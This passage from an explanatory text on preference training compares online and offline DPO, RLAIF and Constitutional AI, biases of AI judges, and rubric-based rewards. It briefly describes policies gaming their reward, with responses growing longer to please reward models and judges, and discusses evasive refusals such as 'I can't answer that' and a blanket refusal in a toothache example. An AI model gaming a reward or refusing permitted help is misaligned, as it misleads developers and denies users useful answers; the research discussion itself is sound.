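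Semi-online DPO scored close to online DPO on most measures, except on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, where refreshing every 10 steps scored 7 points lower. Refreshing every 100 steps worked well in maths but made training too unstable on these open-ended prompts.

No people judged these responses, and the gains are suspiciously large. With GPT-4o as judge, the online DPO model scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval, well above the 43.5 of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, but on Arena-Hard it scored 50.4, below the larger model's 56.4. Responses also grew longer during online training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues chose their checkpoints using a length-adjusted reward, which limits this problem but doesn't rule it out.

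The training also lowered accuracy on a set of maths problems from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. This fits the poor results Malik and colleagues got from mismatched reward models, since most of their tests had checkable answers. A downloaded reward model can raise chat scores while making the policy worse at other tasks.

Lanchantin and colleagues then trained the same chat model on maths problems, using a program to check the answers. Its maths accuracy recovered to 54.7 per cent, and its AlpacaEval score rose from 62.8 to 71.9 without more preference labels. Some AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard prompts involve maths or code, which may explain part of this gain.

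The gap between online and offline training was 23 to 30 points on AlpacaEval, far larger than the 3.4-point gap between PPO and DPO in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different starting models, reward models and training lengths, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

### What fresh scores cost

Online DPO needs a person or a model to score each new batch of responses. With 32 prompts per step, a run of 1,500 steps uses up to 48,000 pairs. Human labels for that many pairs would cost $48,000 to $480,000 at $1 to $10 each, and labellers would have to finish each batch before training could continue. In practice, online DPO needs a reward model or an AI judge, which brings back part of the cost that DPO removed.

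The reward model adds little memory. With 8-billion-parameter networks, online DPO needs 160 GB, the same as GRPO. Most of the added compute goes to generating responses throughout training.

Semi-online DPO reduces the time machines spend waiting, but not the number of responses they generate. If the sampling model changes only every 10 steps, some machines can generate the responses for all 10 steps while others train. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to be most useful for large models, which are slow to generate text.

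In *Beyond Online Sampling*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe sampling and scoring as major bottlenecks in online DPO. To avoid fresh sampling, they propose paraphrasing the responses in an existing dataset to resemble the policy's own. This method requires no explicit reward model.

None of this necessarily requires more human labels, because a reward model trained on the existing comparisons can do the scoring. But it isn't obvious why its scores should help, since the reward model contains no information about people's preferences that wasn't in the original labels.

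### Judging as an easier task than writing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) confirms that, in theory, training a reward model first has no advantage if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

Swamy and colleagues got a different result in their experiments, which trained small Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used the same human comparisons, starting model and DPO loss for offline and online DPO. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. The online model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed roughly the same when they used only a fraction of the comparisons.

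They attribute this to a gap in difficulty between writing a response and judging one. A reader can recognise a good letter to an estranged brother from a few features, such as whether it mentions the funeral and avoids blame, but writing the letter means choosing every word so that they all work together. If judging is simpler, a network can learn it from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning can then search for responses that the network scores highly. DPO has to learn the harder task of writing directly from the labels.

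Several results support this. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones did, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Separate reward models also predicted unseen human choices better than DPO's implicit reward did, even though both were trained on the same data.

Swamy and colleagues also tested two cases where writing a summary was no harder than judging one. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and online training improved the win rate by about 1 point. In the second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how closely a summary matches the wording of a reference summary. A judge needs the reference summary to apply this score, and anyone who has it could copy it. Online training brought no improvement in this case.

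They also nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training, but this barely helped, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from the quantity of new pairs. They accept that other factors may contribute. Google DeepMind similarly found that updates without a reward model fell behind.

If the explanation is right, a reward model should have a larger advantage on a long letter than on a short summary, but Swamy and colleagues didn't test long writing tasks. Online training would also be a cheap way to get more out of expensive labels.

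### When the policy or the reward model is too weak

RLHF and DPO are equivalent only if their networks can represent the right answer. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) analyzed cases where they can't, assuming unlimited labels and perfect training. They judged each method by the true reward its policy earns, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model.

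| | Reward model strong enough | Reward model too weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy strong enough** | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better |
| **Policy too weak** | RLHF does at least as well, sometimes better | Either can win |

A small example shows why a weak policy hurts DPO. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write a good letter to the brother, a clumsy letter or a list of tips. Their true rewards are 4, −1 and 0, and β is 1. The policy can make letters more or less likely, but it has to give the good letter and the clumsy one the same probability.

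RLHF averages the rewards of the two letters, which gives 1.5, and the best available policy then writes a letter 90 per cent of the time. DPO instead uses people's choices. People prefer the good letter to the tips 98 per cent of the time and the clumsy letter to the tips 27 per cent of the time, an average of 63 per cent. This corresponds to an implicit reward of 0.51, so the DPO policy writes a letter 77 per cent of the time. After the drift penalty, its average reward is 1.13, compared with 1.20 for RLHF.

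DPO falls short of RLHF because it learns from the probability that one response is preferred to another, which can't exceed 100 per cent. A very large advantage in quality therefore affects training little more than a moderate one would. Shi and colleagues prove that even online DPO, which collects fresh responses during training, can perform worse than RLHF when the policy is too weak.

Suppose the policy can distinguish the two letters but the reward model can't. The reward model scores both letters 0.51, so RLHF trains a policy to write the clumsy letter as often as the good one. DPO avoids this error because it doesn't use a separate reward model, and its policy writes the good letter 98 per cent of the time.

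If both networks are too weak in exactly the same way, RLHF and offline DPO again perform equally well. Online DPO can outperform them because it collects comparisons on the kinds of responses the policy currently generates. RLHF's reward model learns from older responses and may use its limited capacity on differences that no longer matter.

It's hard to say which case applies to a real project. InstructGPT's reward model was much smaller than its largest policy, which suggests that reward models may be the weaker part. But Shi and colleagues argue that the policy's task is harder. A reward model only has to score a finished letter, while a policy has to choose each token based on how well all the possible continuations would turn out. A policy is therefore more likely to be too weak than a reward model of the same size.

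Shi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) matched the predictions. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they restricted the reward model instead. Another model supplied the "true" reward, so the experiments test the theory but don't show how often each case occurs with human preferences. They also suggest that DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper because the reward model was weak.

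### Sparse preferences and the number of labels

Because labels are always limited, Shi and colleagues also compared how quickly the two methods learn from them. They assumed that a model represents each response with *d* features, only *k* of which affect people's preferences. Someone choosing between two letters might care about tone and length but not about hundreds of other features in the model.

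A reward model can exploit this by giving most features a weight of zero. DPO can't do so as easily, because its policy also has to represent how early words affect what comes later. That mixes the few relevant features with everything else the language model knows. For *n* comparisons, the average squared error in the estimated reward gaps is then of the order of:

$$\text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{Reward learning: } \frac{k \log d}{n}$$

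With 1,000 features, of which 50 matter, and a million comparisons, DPO's error is about 0.001 and reward learning's is about 0.00035. DPO would need 2.9 million comparisons to match reward learning, which would add $1.9 million at $1 per label. If only 10 features mattered, DPO would need about 14 million comparisons. These figures ignore the constants in the formulas, so they show how the gap scales but can't be used to budget a project.

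A share of 5 per cent is plausible. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which effective reward models used 4.2 to 7.5 per cent of their features. At those shares, with 1,000 features, reward learning is about 2 to 3.5 times as efficient as DPO.

The proof is limited to two-token responses, and DPO's minimum error applies only when *n* is at least on the order of *d*², or about a million comparisons in this example. Reward learning also needs a strict cap on the number of features it uses, and finding the best set under that cap can take an impractical amount of computing.

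A more practical method, which penalises large weights, has a weaker guarantee:

$$\sqrt{\frac{k \log d}{n}}$$

In the example this comes to about 0.019, much worse than DPO's 0.001. The 0.019 is only an upper limit, so the real error may be lower, but the theorem doesn't show that the practical method beats DPO at that scale. The standard reward-model loss includes neither the cap nor the penalty.

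Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once as a reward model and once with DPO. The separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell, for both general quality and safety. This agrees with Swamy and colleagues' results on unseen human choices, though neither experiment shows that sparse preferences are the cause.

### Matching online training with old responses

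If DPO falls short because it lacks fresh responses, a developer might be able to imitate their effect without generating any. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) proposes a way to do this based on prospect theory, which also inspired KTO. According to the theory, people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes, so a 20 per cent chance of winning the top prize might feel like 30 per cent.

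Liu and colleagues argue that training should reflect how likely a model's responses seem to people, which can differ from their actual probabilities. Fresh samples from the model being trained come closer to these perceived probabilities than old responses from other models do. PPO and GRPO also limit how far a token's probability can change in one update, and Liu and colleagues show mathematically that this limit resembles the way people misperceive probabilities.

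The Humanline method makes two changes to an existing loss such as DPO's. Every few steps, it replaces the reference model with the policy from one step earlier. It also limits the ratio of the policy's probability for each token to the reference model's before calculating the loss. In the chat experiments, this ratio was kept between 0.22 and 4.48.

The Humanline paper compared offline training on old responses with online training on fresh ones, using DPO, KTO and GRPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback. A reward model labelled both sets of responses, and GPT-4.1 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2. Online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training. With the Humanline changes, offline training did about as well as online training.

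Online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as offline GRPO. The Humanline version matched the online result in about twice the time of offline GRPO. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, but fully closing the gap with online GRPO also required the limits on token probabilities.

Humanline doesn't work with every dataset. Results were significantly worse when Liu and colleagues trained on the quarter of responses that were least likely under the starting model. A developer can check for this problem before training, with little compute, by calculating the responses' average log-probability per token under that model. Ordinary DPO users can also calculate the reference model's probabilities once and store them, but Humanline users can't because the reference model keeps changing.

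The psychological explanation is less certain than the benchmark results. Liu and colleagues assumed that people distort the probabilities of a model's responses in the same way as probabilities in experiments with money, but didn't measure this. Humanline also helped in maths, where it let them sample new responses 64 times less often without losing accuracy. A program checked those answers, so human perception had no obvious role. A simpler explanation might be that a reference model close to the policy keeps the training signal useful for longer.

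Humanline is also consistent with the argument that judging is easier than writing, because its offline labels came from a reward model and the training data therefore already contained that model's judgements. It does challenge the idea that the policy must keep producing new responses. Lanchantin and colleagues, by contrast, kept the reference model fixed in their open-ended experiments and closed the gap with fresh responses alone. Developers may therefore be able to close the gap by refreshing either the responses or the reference model.

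### When offline DPO is worth choosing

Offline DPO is easiest to justify when the preference pairs already exist and the labels were cheap. With AI labels, it costs almost two thirds less than PPO. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, offline training brought a quarter to a half of the improvement from online training. If that holds elsewhere, a small team may reasonably accept the smaller improvement for the lower cost.

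If the developer has paid for human labels, DPO saves only about 2 per cent of the total cost. Giving up half or more of the possible improvement for so small a saving makes little sense, unless the team lacks the staff to run online training.

If other models wrote the preference pairs, fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO can help, as it did in Xu and colleagues' safety experiment. If a specialised task such as counselling has no reliable reward model, offline DPO avoids training the policy for thousands of steps against an unreliable one.

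Ivison and colleagues list Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Mixtral-Instruct among the strong early models that used DPO. Larger projects have since tended to combine DPO with online training. Meta trained Llama 4, released in April 2025, with online reinforcement learning and then a light round of DPO to fix remaining problems with response quality. The Allen Institute for AI used DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in Olmo 3, released in November 2025. Hugging Face's SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from July 2025, used a close variant of DPO and no reinforcement learning.

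## AI judges in place of human labellers

Switching from PPO to DPO doesn't reduce the cost of human labels, but reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) removes most of it by having a language model do the labelling. In tests with human raters, models trained this way have often done about as well as models trained on human labels. However, an AI judge tends to repeat the same errors, and collecting more of its labels doesn't correct them.

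### How a model labels a pair

In the procedure that Lee and colleagues used, the judge's prompt starts with instructions, followed by the user's request and two numbered responses. It ends with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=", so the next token should be a 1 or a 2. The developer takes the log-probabilities of those two tokens, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and converts them into a probability that response 1 is better:

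$$P(1) = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}}$$

The judge then reads the pair again with the responses in the opposite order, and the developer averages the two results. Suppose the judge gives the short letter to the brother an 80 per cent chance of being better when it comes first and 60 per cent when it comes second. The average, 70 per cent, is a soft label. If a judge ignored the text and always gave the first response 90 per cent, the average would be 50 per cent, so a pure position bias would produce a tie.

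With a soft label *q*, the reward model's loss becomes:

$$-q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Here Δ is the letter's reward minus the advice page's reward. When *q* is 0.7, the loss is lowest at Δ = 0.85, where the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 70 per cent chance of choosing the letter. With a single human choice, *q* is 1 and the loss keeps falling as Δ grows.

The judge can also write out its reasoning before it chooses, which raised its agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1 to 77.5 per cent. But putting eight worked examples in the prompt cut agreement from 77.4 to 69.8 per cent, and averaging the verdicts from 16 sampled explanations also lowered it.

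In direct RLAIF, the developer skips the reward model, and the judge rates each new response from 1 to 10 while the policy trains. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each number's token and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If the judge gives 7 and 8 a probability of one half each, the average is 7.5 before rescaling. This avoids the problem of a reward model becoming less accurate as the policy's responses drift away from the data it was trained on. However, the judge has to read every response the policy generates during training, which is expensive if the judge is large. Lee and colleagues used a small judge, and human raters preferred the resulting policy's summaries 60 per cent of the time over those of a policy whose reward model had learned from a judge of the same size.

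Developers seldom need to train their own judge. According to Lambert, leading models already get extensive training as judges, so a custom judge is worthwhile mainly for tasks that depend on private information.

### Constitutional AI and its written principles

The term RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harm. Instead, they wrote 16 principles for judging harmful responses. Under one of these, the judge chooses the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

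The first stage produces examples for supervised fine-tuning. In one case, a user asks a model trained only to be helpful how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The developer then prompts the model to criticise this response and rewrite it according to a randomly chosen principle. The revision warns that hacking is an invasion of privacy. Bai and colleagues generated four revisions per prompt and fine-tuned a fresh model on them, along with ordinary helpful responses.

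In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and a judge chooses between them using another randomly chosen principle. This produced 182,831 AI comparisons. Bai and colleagues mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still supplied over 40 per cent of the labels in the first RLAIF system.

The principles replace the instructions a developer would write for human labellers. The developer can change the principles and run the judge again. Collecting 182,831 labels again would cost about $183,000 with human labellers at $1 each, compared with about $1,800 with an AI judge at a cent each. When early models gave accusatory responses, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage this, and the responses seemed to improve.

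Crowdworkers rated the final models as more harmless than equally helpful models trained on human labels. Part of that advantage may come from a change in instructions. The models trained on human labels had learned from labellers who favoured evasive answers such as "I can't answer that", whereas Anthropic told the crowdworkers in the new tests to prefer responses that explained their objections.

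Too much training also led some models to use stock phrases, such as telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" when refusing harmful requests. When the judge reasoned before choosing between responses, it gave probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent. These overconfident labels made the trained model's responses more extreme, and Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent.

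### RLAIF against RLHF

In 2023, Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of replacing human labels with AI ones, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. They took existing human comparisons for three tasks (summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue) and had PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used the same reinforcement learning algorithm to train a small model, PaLM 2 XS, against each reward model. Three people assessed each set of responses.

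| Comparison | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF against SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF against SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF against RLHF | 52% | 50% |

RLAIF and RLHF were statistically indistinguishable on both tasks. Longer summaries accounted for much of each method's lead over supervised fine-tuning, to about the same extent. For harmless dialogue, raters judged 88 per cent of RLAIF's responses harmless, compared with 76 per cent for RLHF and 64 per cent for supervised fine-tuning.

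The policies tied on summaries and helpful dialogue even though the reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately. On summaries, the reward model trained on human labels predicted 79.3 per cent of held-out human choices, and the one trained on AI labels predicted 74.2 per cent. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0 and 67.8 per cent. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, too, a reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to how well the policy trained with it performed.

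PaLM 2 L agreed with human labels on 78 per cent of summary pairs, slightly above the 73 to 77 per cent at which people agree with each other on that dataset. Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human had been confident, so the result does not show that the model is better than a human labeller. Agreement was lower in dialogue, at about 69 per cent for helpfulness and 72 per cent for harmlessness. Smaller models also agreed with people less often, and the smallest PaLM 2 model did so on only 62.7 per cent of summary pairs.

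Combining human and AI labels didn't improve summaries. A policy trained on both beat supervised fine-tuning 71 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for one trained only on human labels. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and raters had no clear preference between the two policies. Lee and colleagues suggest that using many more AI labels, or training on AI labels before human ones, might help, but they tested neither.

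The summaries were short and the policies small, so the tie may not hold for long advice or fiction. Lee and colleagues still consider carefully trained human experts the gold standard in high-stakes areas such as medicine, law and employment.

### What an AI label costs

The $0.06 estimate for an AI label covers two readings of each pair, one in each order. A reading used 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of output. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens, so the total was:

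$$2 \times (0.83 \times \$0.03 + 0.061 \times \$0.06) \approx \$0.057$$

Lambert's 2026 figure of under a cent is for a leading model, and smaller open models cost even less. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter model voted 32 times on each pair. Including the cost of generating the text, each pair cost $0.010 for dialogue and $0.019 for summaries, or about 0.03 to 0.06 cents per vote. At these prices, 100,000 pairs would cost about $1,000 to $2,000 with 32 votes each, or less than $100 with one.

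### Later comparisons of human and AI labels

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT to label responses to 18,500 Chinese and English prompts. After training on these labels, the model's responses were preferred more often by human evaluators than before, but the satisfaction rate fell by 4.58 per cent. ChatGPT had favoured detail and attractive style over correct answers. Its labels matched manual ones on 78 per cent of open questions, but only 56 per cent of maths problems and 48 per cent of multiple-choice questions.

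Li and colleagues solved much of this problem by having the judge first check responses against standard answers. Satisfaction then rose by 2.08 per cent over the starting model. But some requests have no standard answer, for example a letter to an estranged brother. If the reply also includes advice about their father's will, the judge may reward advice that is confident but wrong.

*RLTHF* (2025) compared DPO policies trained on human and AI labels. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the win rate was 55.7 per cent with human labels and 49.2 per cent with GPT-4o labels. On Reddit summaries, the gap was one point (60.2 to 59.2) with GPT-4o and almost four points with the cheaper GPT-4o mini. RLAIF's tie with RLHF in the 2023 dialogue test therefore doesn't hold for every judge and training method.

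Banerjee and colleagues asked what a developer can buy with a fixed budget. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. They estimated that a human comparison cost $1.30, and that $100 could buy either 76 human comparisons or nearly 10,000 synthetic ones for dialogue.

Synthetic data outperformed human data at every budget where both were tested, from $100 to $1,000, but most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. After that, performance levelled off or fell. In helpful dialogue, human data beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but only with a budget of $13,000. In summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best win rate was 59 per cent with human data and 72 per cent with synthetic data. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally produced worse results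 than using the better source alone.

These results don't show the effect of the judge alone, because a language model also wrote the synthetic prompts and responses. The human summary comparisons date from 2020, and fine-tuning on newer synthetic responses may have helped regardless of who chose between them. The source of the human data also mattered, since training on preferences inferred from Reddit scores made all three models worse.

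### Why more labels reduce noise but not bias

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise means errors that vary from label to label and tend to cancel out when averaged, whereas bias means errors in a consistent direction, which averaging doesn't remove.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer short letters to long ones, and the true figure is 60 per cent. Human labellers are a fair sample of those people. An AI judge likes length slightly more than people do and picks the short letter 55 per cent of the time. With *n* labels, the typical error is:

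$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*p* is the rate at which the labeller picks the short letter, and *b* is the difference between *p* and the true rate. *b* is zero for people and 0.05 for the AI judge. The table assumes a human label costs $1 and an AI label costs $0.01.

| Budget | Human labels | Typical error | AI labels | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10 | 15.5 points | 1,000 | 5.2 points |
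| $100 | 100 | 4.9 points | 10,000 | 5.0 points |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 points | 100,000 | 5.0 points |
| $10,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1,000,000 | 5.0 points |

AI labels are the better buy for budgets up to about $95. Above that, human labels are better, because even a million AI labels can't bring the error below 5 points. *Human or Synthetic?* reports a similar pattern for helpful dialogue, where synthetic data is ahead at first and human data catches up at a much larger budget. However, the limited variety of the synthetic text could also explain why its gains level off.

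Asking the same judge about a pair again helps even less than labelling new pairs. On average, about 92 per cent of the 32 votes on each dialogue pair agreed with the majority, as did 88 per cent for summaries. The extra votes removed a little randomness but did not correct the judge's biases. Some other judges are less consistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found a roughly 40-fold difference between judges in how consistently they repeated their verdicts.

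Human labels also contain bias. A consistent bias from any source can do more harm than its size in the labels suggests, because overoptimisation amplifies it. Lambert recommends trying AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human labels eventually.

### Position, length and familiar text

Position bias is the easiest to measure, because a developer only has to swap the two responses and run the judge again. In Lee and colleagues' tests, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times for 18 per cent of pairs, and PaLM 2 XS did so for 56 per cent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first response's win rate was from 50 per cent for 21 judges. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B.

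The five 2026 models that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested as judges showed almost no position bias, but it persists in some cheaper models. *BayesJudge* (2026) identified 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the responses, and in 794 of them the model chose whichever response came second. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 78.7 per cent of the pairs in one dataset of long-form writing.

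Judging each pair in both orders doubles the labelling cost, but it identifies unreliable labels. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that changed with the order matched the reference answer only 47 to 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance, compared with 60 to 69 per cent for stable verdicts. Averaging the verdicts from the two orders gives an unstable pair a label near 50 per cent, so the pair has little influence on training.

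Swapping the order of the responses does not correct for length bias, because the longer response is longer in either position. All five of the 2026 judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* favoured longer text. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, measured length bias relative to human annotators. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more, while two smaller models favoured them slightly less. When annotators called a tie and the judge picked a winner, it chose the longer response 68.7 per cent of the time.

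Judges also favour text like their own. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used judges from four families of open models to compare responses to 194 prompts. No judge assessed its own responses, but each favoured responses from its own family more than the other judges did. The advantage ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and remained after adjusting for quality with human labels.

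Familiarity may explain much of this. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the measured family effect shrank by 61 per cent, though they don't treat that as proof that familiarity causes the effect. The judges were older open models, so the exact figures may not apply to models of late 2026.

### Training on one AI judge and testing with another

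Testing the policy with a judge from a different model family than the one that supplied the labels reduces the risk that the policy wins by imitating its judge. It doesn't help with biases that both judges share.

Suppose training makes a policy's answers longer but no better, and people rate every comparison with the old policy a tie. At the average rate in *PRIMEAPE*, an AI judge would still choose the longer answer in about 69 per cent of the comparisons where it picked a winner, and the developer would wrongly see a large improvement.

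Banerjee and colleagues used AI judges from two companies, Qwen-3-32B to produce labels and gpt-oss-20b for testing. Two of the researchers also labelled 50 test comparisons per task themselves. The test judge agreed with them 66 to 78 per cent of the time, while they agreed with each other on 80 per cent of dialogue comparisons and 60 per cent of summary comparisons. With only 50 comparisons per task, each figure could be off by about 13 points. Similar agreement rates also don't rule out a shared preference for length.

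A larger human test, in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), gives better evidence. Four AI judges and a group of human annotators compared a policy before and after reinforcement learning. By majority verdict, the trained policy had 63.3 per cent wins and 13.3 per cent losses with the AI judges, and 50.7 per cent wins, 8.7 per cent losses and far more ties with the humans. The annotators agreed that training had helped, but saw no difference in many cases where the AI judges picked a winner. The annotators weren't experts, and the test was still small.

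A developer could measure a win rate to within about 3 percentage points by having people judge 1,000 test pairs. At $1 to $10 per judgement, this would cost $1,000 to $10,000, so a developer can afford a human test even when human training labels are too expensive.

### What a label is for

An AI judge's agreement with people shows that it is a good substitute only if the purpose of a label is to be accurate. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that labels can have other purposes. Labellers may be extending the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. They may be providing evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the people affected, to decide how a model should behave.

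An AI judge that follows instructions well can assess outputs by a developer's standards, as InstructGPT's labellers did. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected contractors partly for agreeing with them. Those contractors never represented the public, so replacing them with an accurate AI judge would not deprive the public of a say.

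When a label serves as evidence, such as whether a response gives the correct dose of a medicine, its value depends on whether it is right. An AI can also provide evidence about a community's preferences if it predicts them well, but the developer needs real people to check the predictions, and the AI judge may be less accurate for some groups than for others. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people rated two responses as tied, the share of cases in which AI judges favoured the longer one ranged from 53.6 per cent in Yoruba to 79.4 per cent in Spanish.

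If people have a right to make a decision, accurately predicting their choice doesn't transfer that right to an AI judge, just as a poll that perfectly predicts an election doesn't put anyone in office. Coyne's example of such a decision is whether a model should take a position on a politically controversial question or decline to answer.

A defender of AI judges could reply that paid labellers have no such authority, and Coyne agrees that a lone annotator has none. Annotators could have it only as a random or representative group whose decisions the developer had agreed to respect, and few datasets come from such groups. But this doesn't show that AI labels have authority, and it is also a reason to recruit a representative panel when the question calls for one.

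Another reply is that people could choose the principles and leave an AI to apply them, much as officials apply laws that a legislature has passed. Collective Constitutional AI, a variation on Anthropic's method, does this with principles chosen by a representative outside group. But general principles leave many cases open. If the principle is to choose the less harmful response, the judge's training largely determines what counts as harm in a hard case, and the group never voted on that. More specific principles would reduce the judge's discretion but not remove it.

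The objection from authority applies to only part of open-ended training. Coyne thinks a developer may decide matters of tone, but needs evidence about the facts to judge accuracy and evidence about community standards to judge offensiveness. On that view, an AI judge could decide whether the letter to the brother should be warm or formal. Whether a model should encourage people to reconcile with relatives who have mistreated them is more contested, so the case for asking the public is stronger.

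Reserving such questions for people would keep the cost of human labels low. If a representative panel of 1,000 people each decided 20 of them, the 20,000 judgements would cost $20,000 to $200,000 at $1 to $10 each, plus the cost of recruiting the panel. An AI judge could label the other pairs for about a cent each. However, the developer would have to assess the panel's work differently. Low agreement is a warning sign when labellers are trying to identify a fact, but a representative panel may disagree simply because the public does.

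## Written criteria in place of comparisons

An AI judge asked only to pick the better response applies its own standard of quality, which partly rewards length. A rubric, a written list of criteria for one prompt, limits the judge's discretion by having it answer several narrower questions, such as whether the response warns about an overdose. A formula then turns the answers into a reward. Constitutional AI, by contrast, applied the same 16 principles to every harmful prompt.

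### From criteria to a reward

Experts can write the criteria. For HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, calls the cost of such work prohibitive. It is cheaper to have a language model write the criteria, preferably with a good answer included in the prompt.

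*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the cheaper option of having a language model write the criteria. For each prompt, the model read a reference answer and wrote an average of about 7.5 criteria. It marked each one as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9), which describes a mistake the response should avoid.

During training, the policy writes 16 responses to the prompt, and a judge checks each response against each criterion. The reward is the share of the available weight that the response earns:

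$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *w_j* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c_j* is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. In a simpler version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one score out of 10.

GRPO then compares each response's reward with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. The method doesn't require training a reward model, and people do no work after the rubric is finished. A maths problem with a stored answer is a special case in which the rubric has one criterion.

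### A rubric for a question about toothache

Suppose a user writes: "I've taken 4 grams of paracetamol today, the daily maximum, and my tooth still hurts. Can I take more?" An invented rubric with Gunjal and colleagues' weights might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says not to take more paracetamol today | 1.0 (essential) | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids recommending ibuprofen without saying who shouldn't take it | 0.9 (pitfall) | Yes | No |
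| Warns that cold and flu remedies may contain paracetamol | 0.7 (important) | Yes | No |
| Says that fever or a swollen face needs urgent care | 0.7 (important) | Yes | No |
| Suggests a way to ease the pain without medicine | 0.3 (optional) | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 3.3 / 3.6 = 0.92 | 1.3 / 3.6 = 0.36 |

Response A gives the safety information and nothing else. Response B sympathises, tells the user to switch to ibuprofen and suggests a cold compress.

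A third response might be "I can't give medical advice." It gets the 0.9 for the pitfall because it never mentions ibuprofen, and its total reward is 0.25. In a group of these three, *A* is 1.40 for response A, −0.51 for response B and −0.89 for the refusal. But if the policy had produced only response B and the refusal, *A* would be positive for response B, and training would encourage its careless advice about ibuprofen. If every response in a group receives the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

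The criteria therefore have to separate good responses from bad ones. The automated pipeline in *Rubricon* (2026) generates five rubrics for a prompt and keeps the one that best separates strong responses from weak ones. It then adds missing requirements and removes criteria that weak or evasive responses can satisfy, like the ibuprofen criterion above.

### Results in medicine and science

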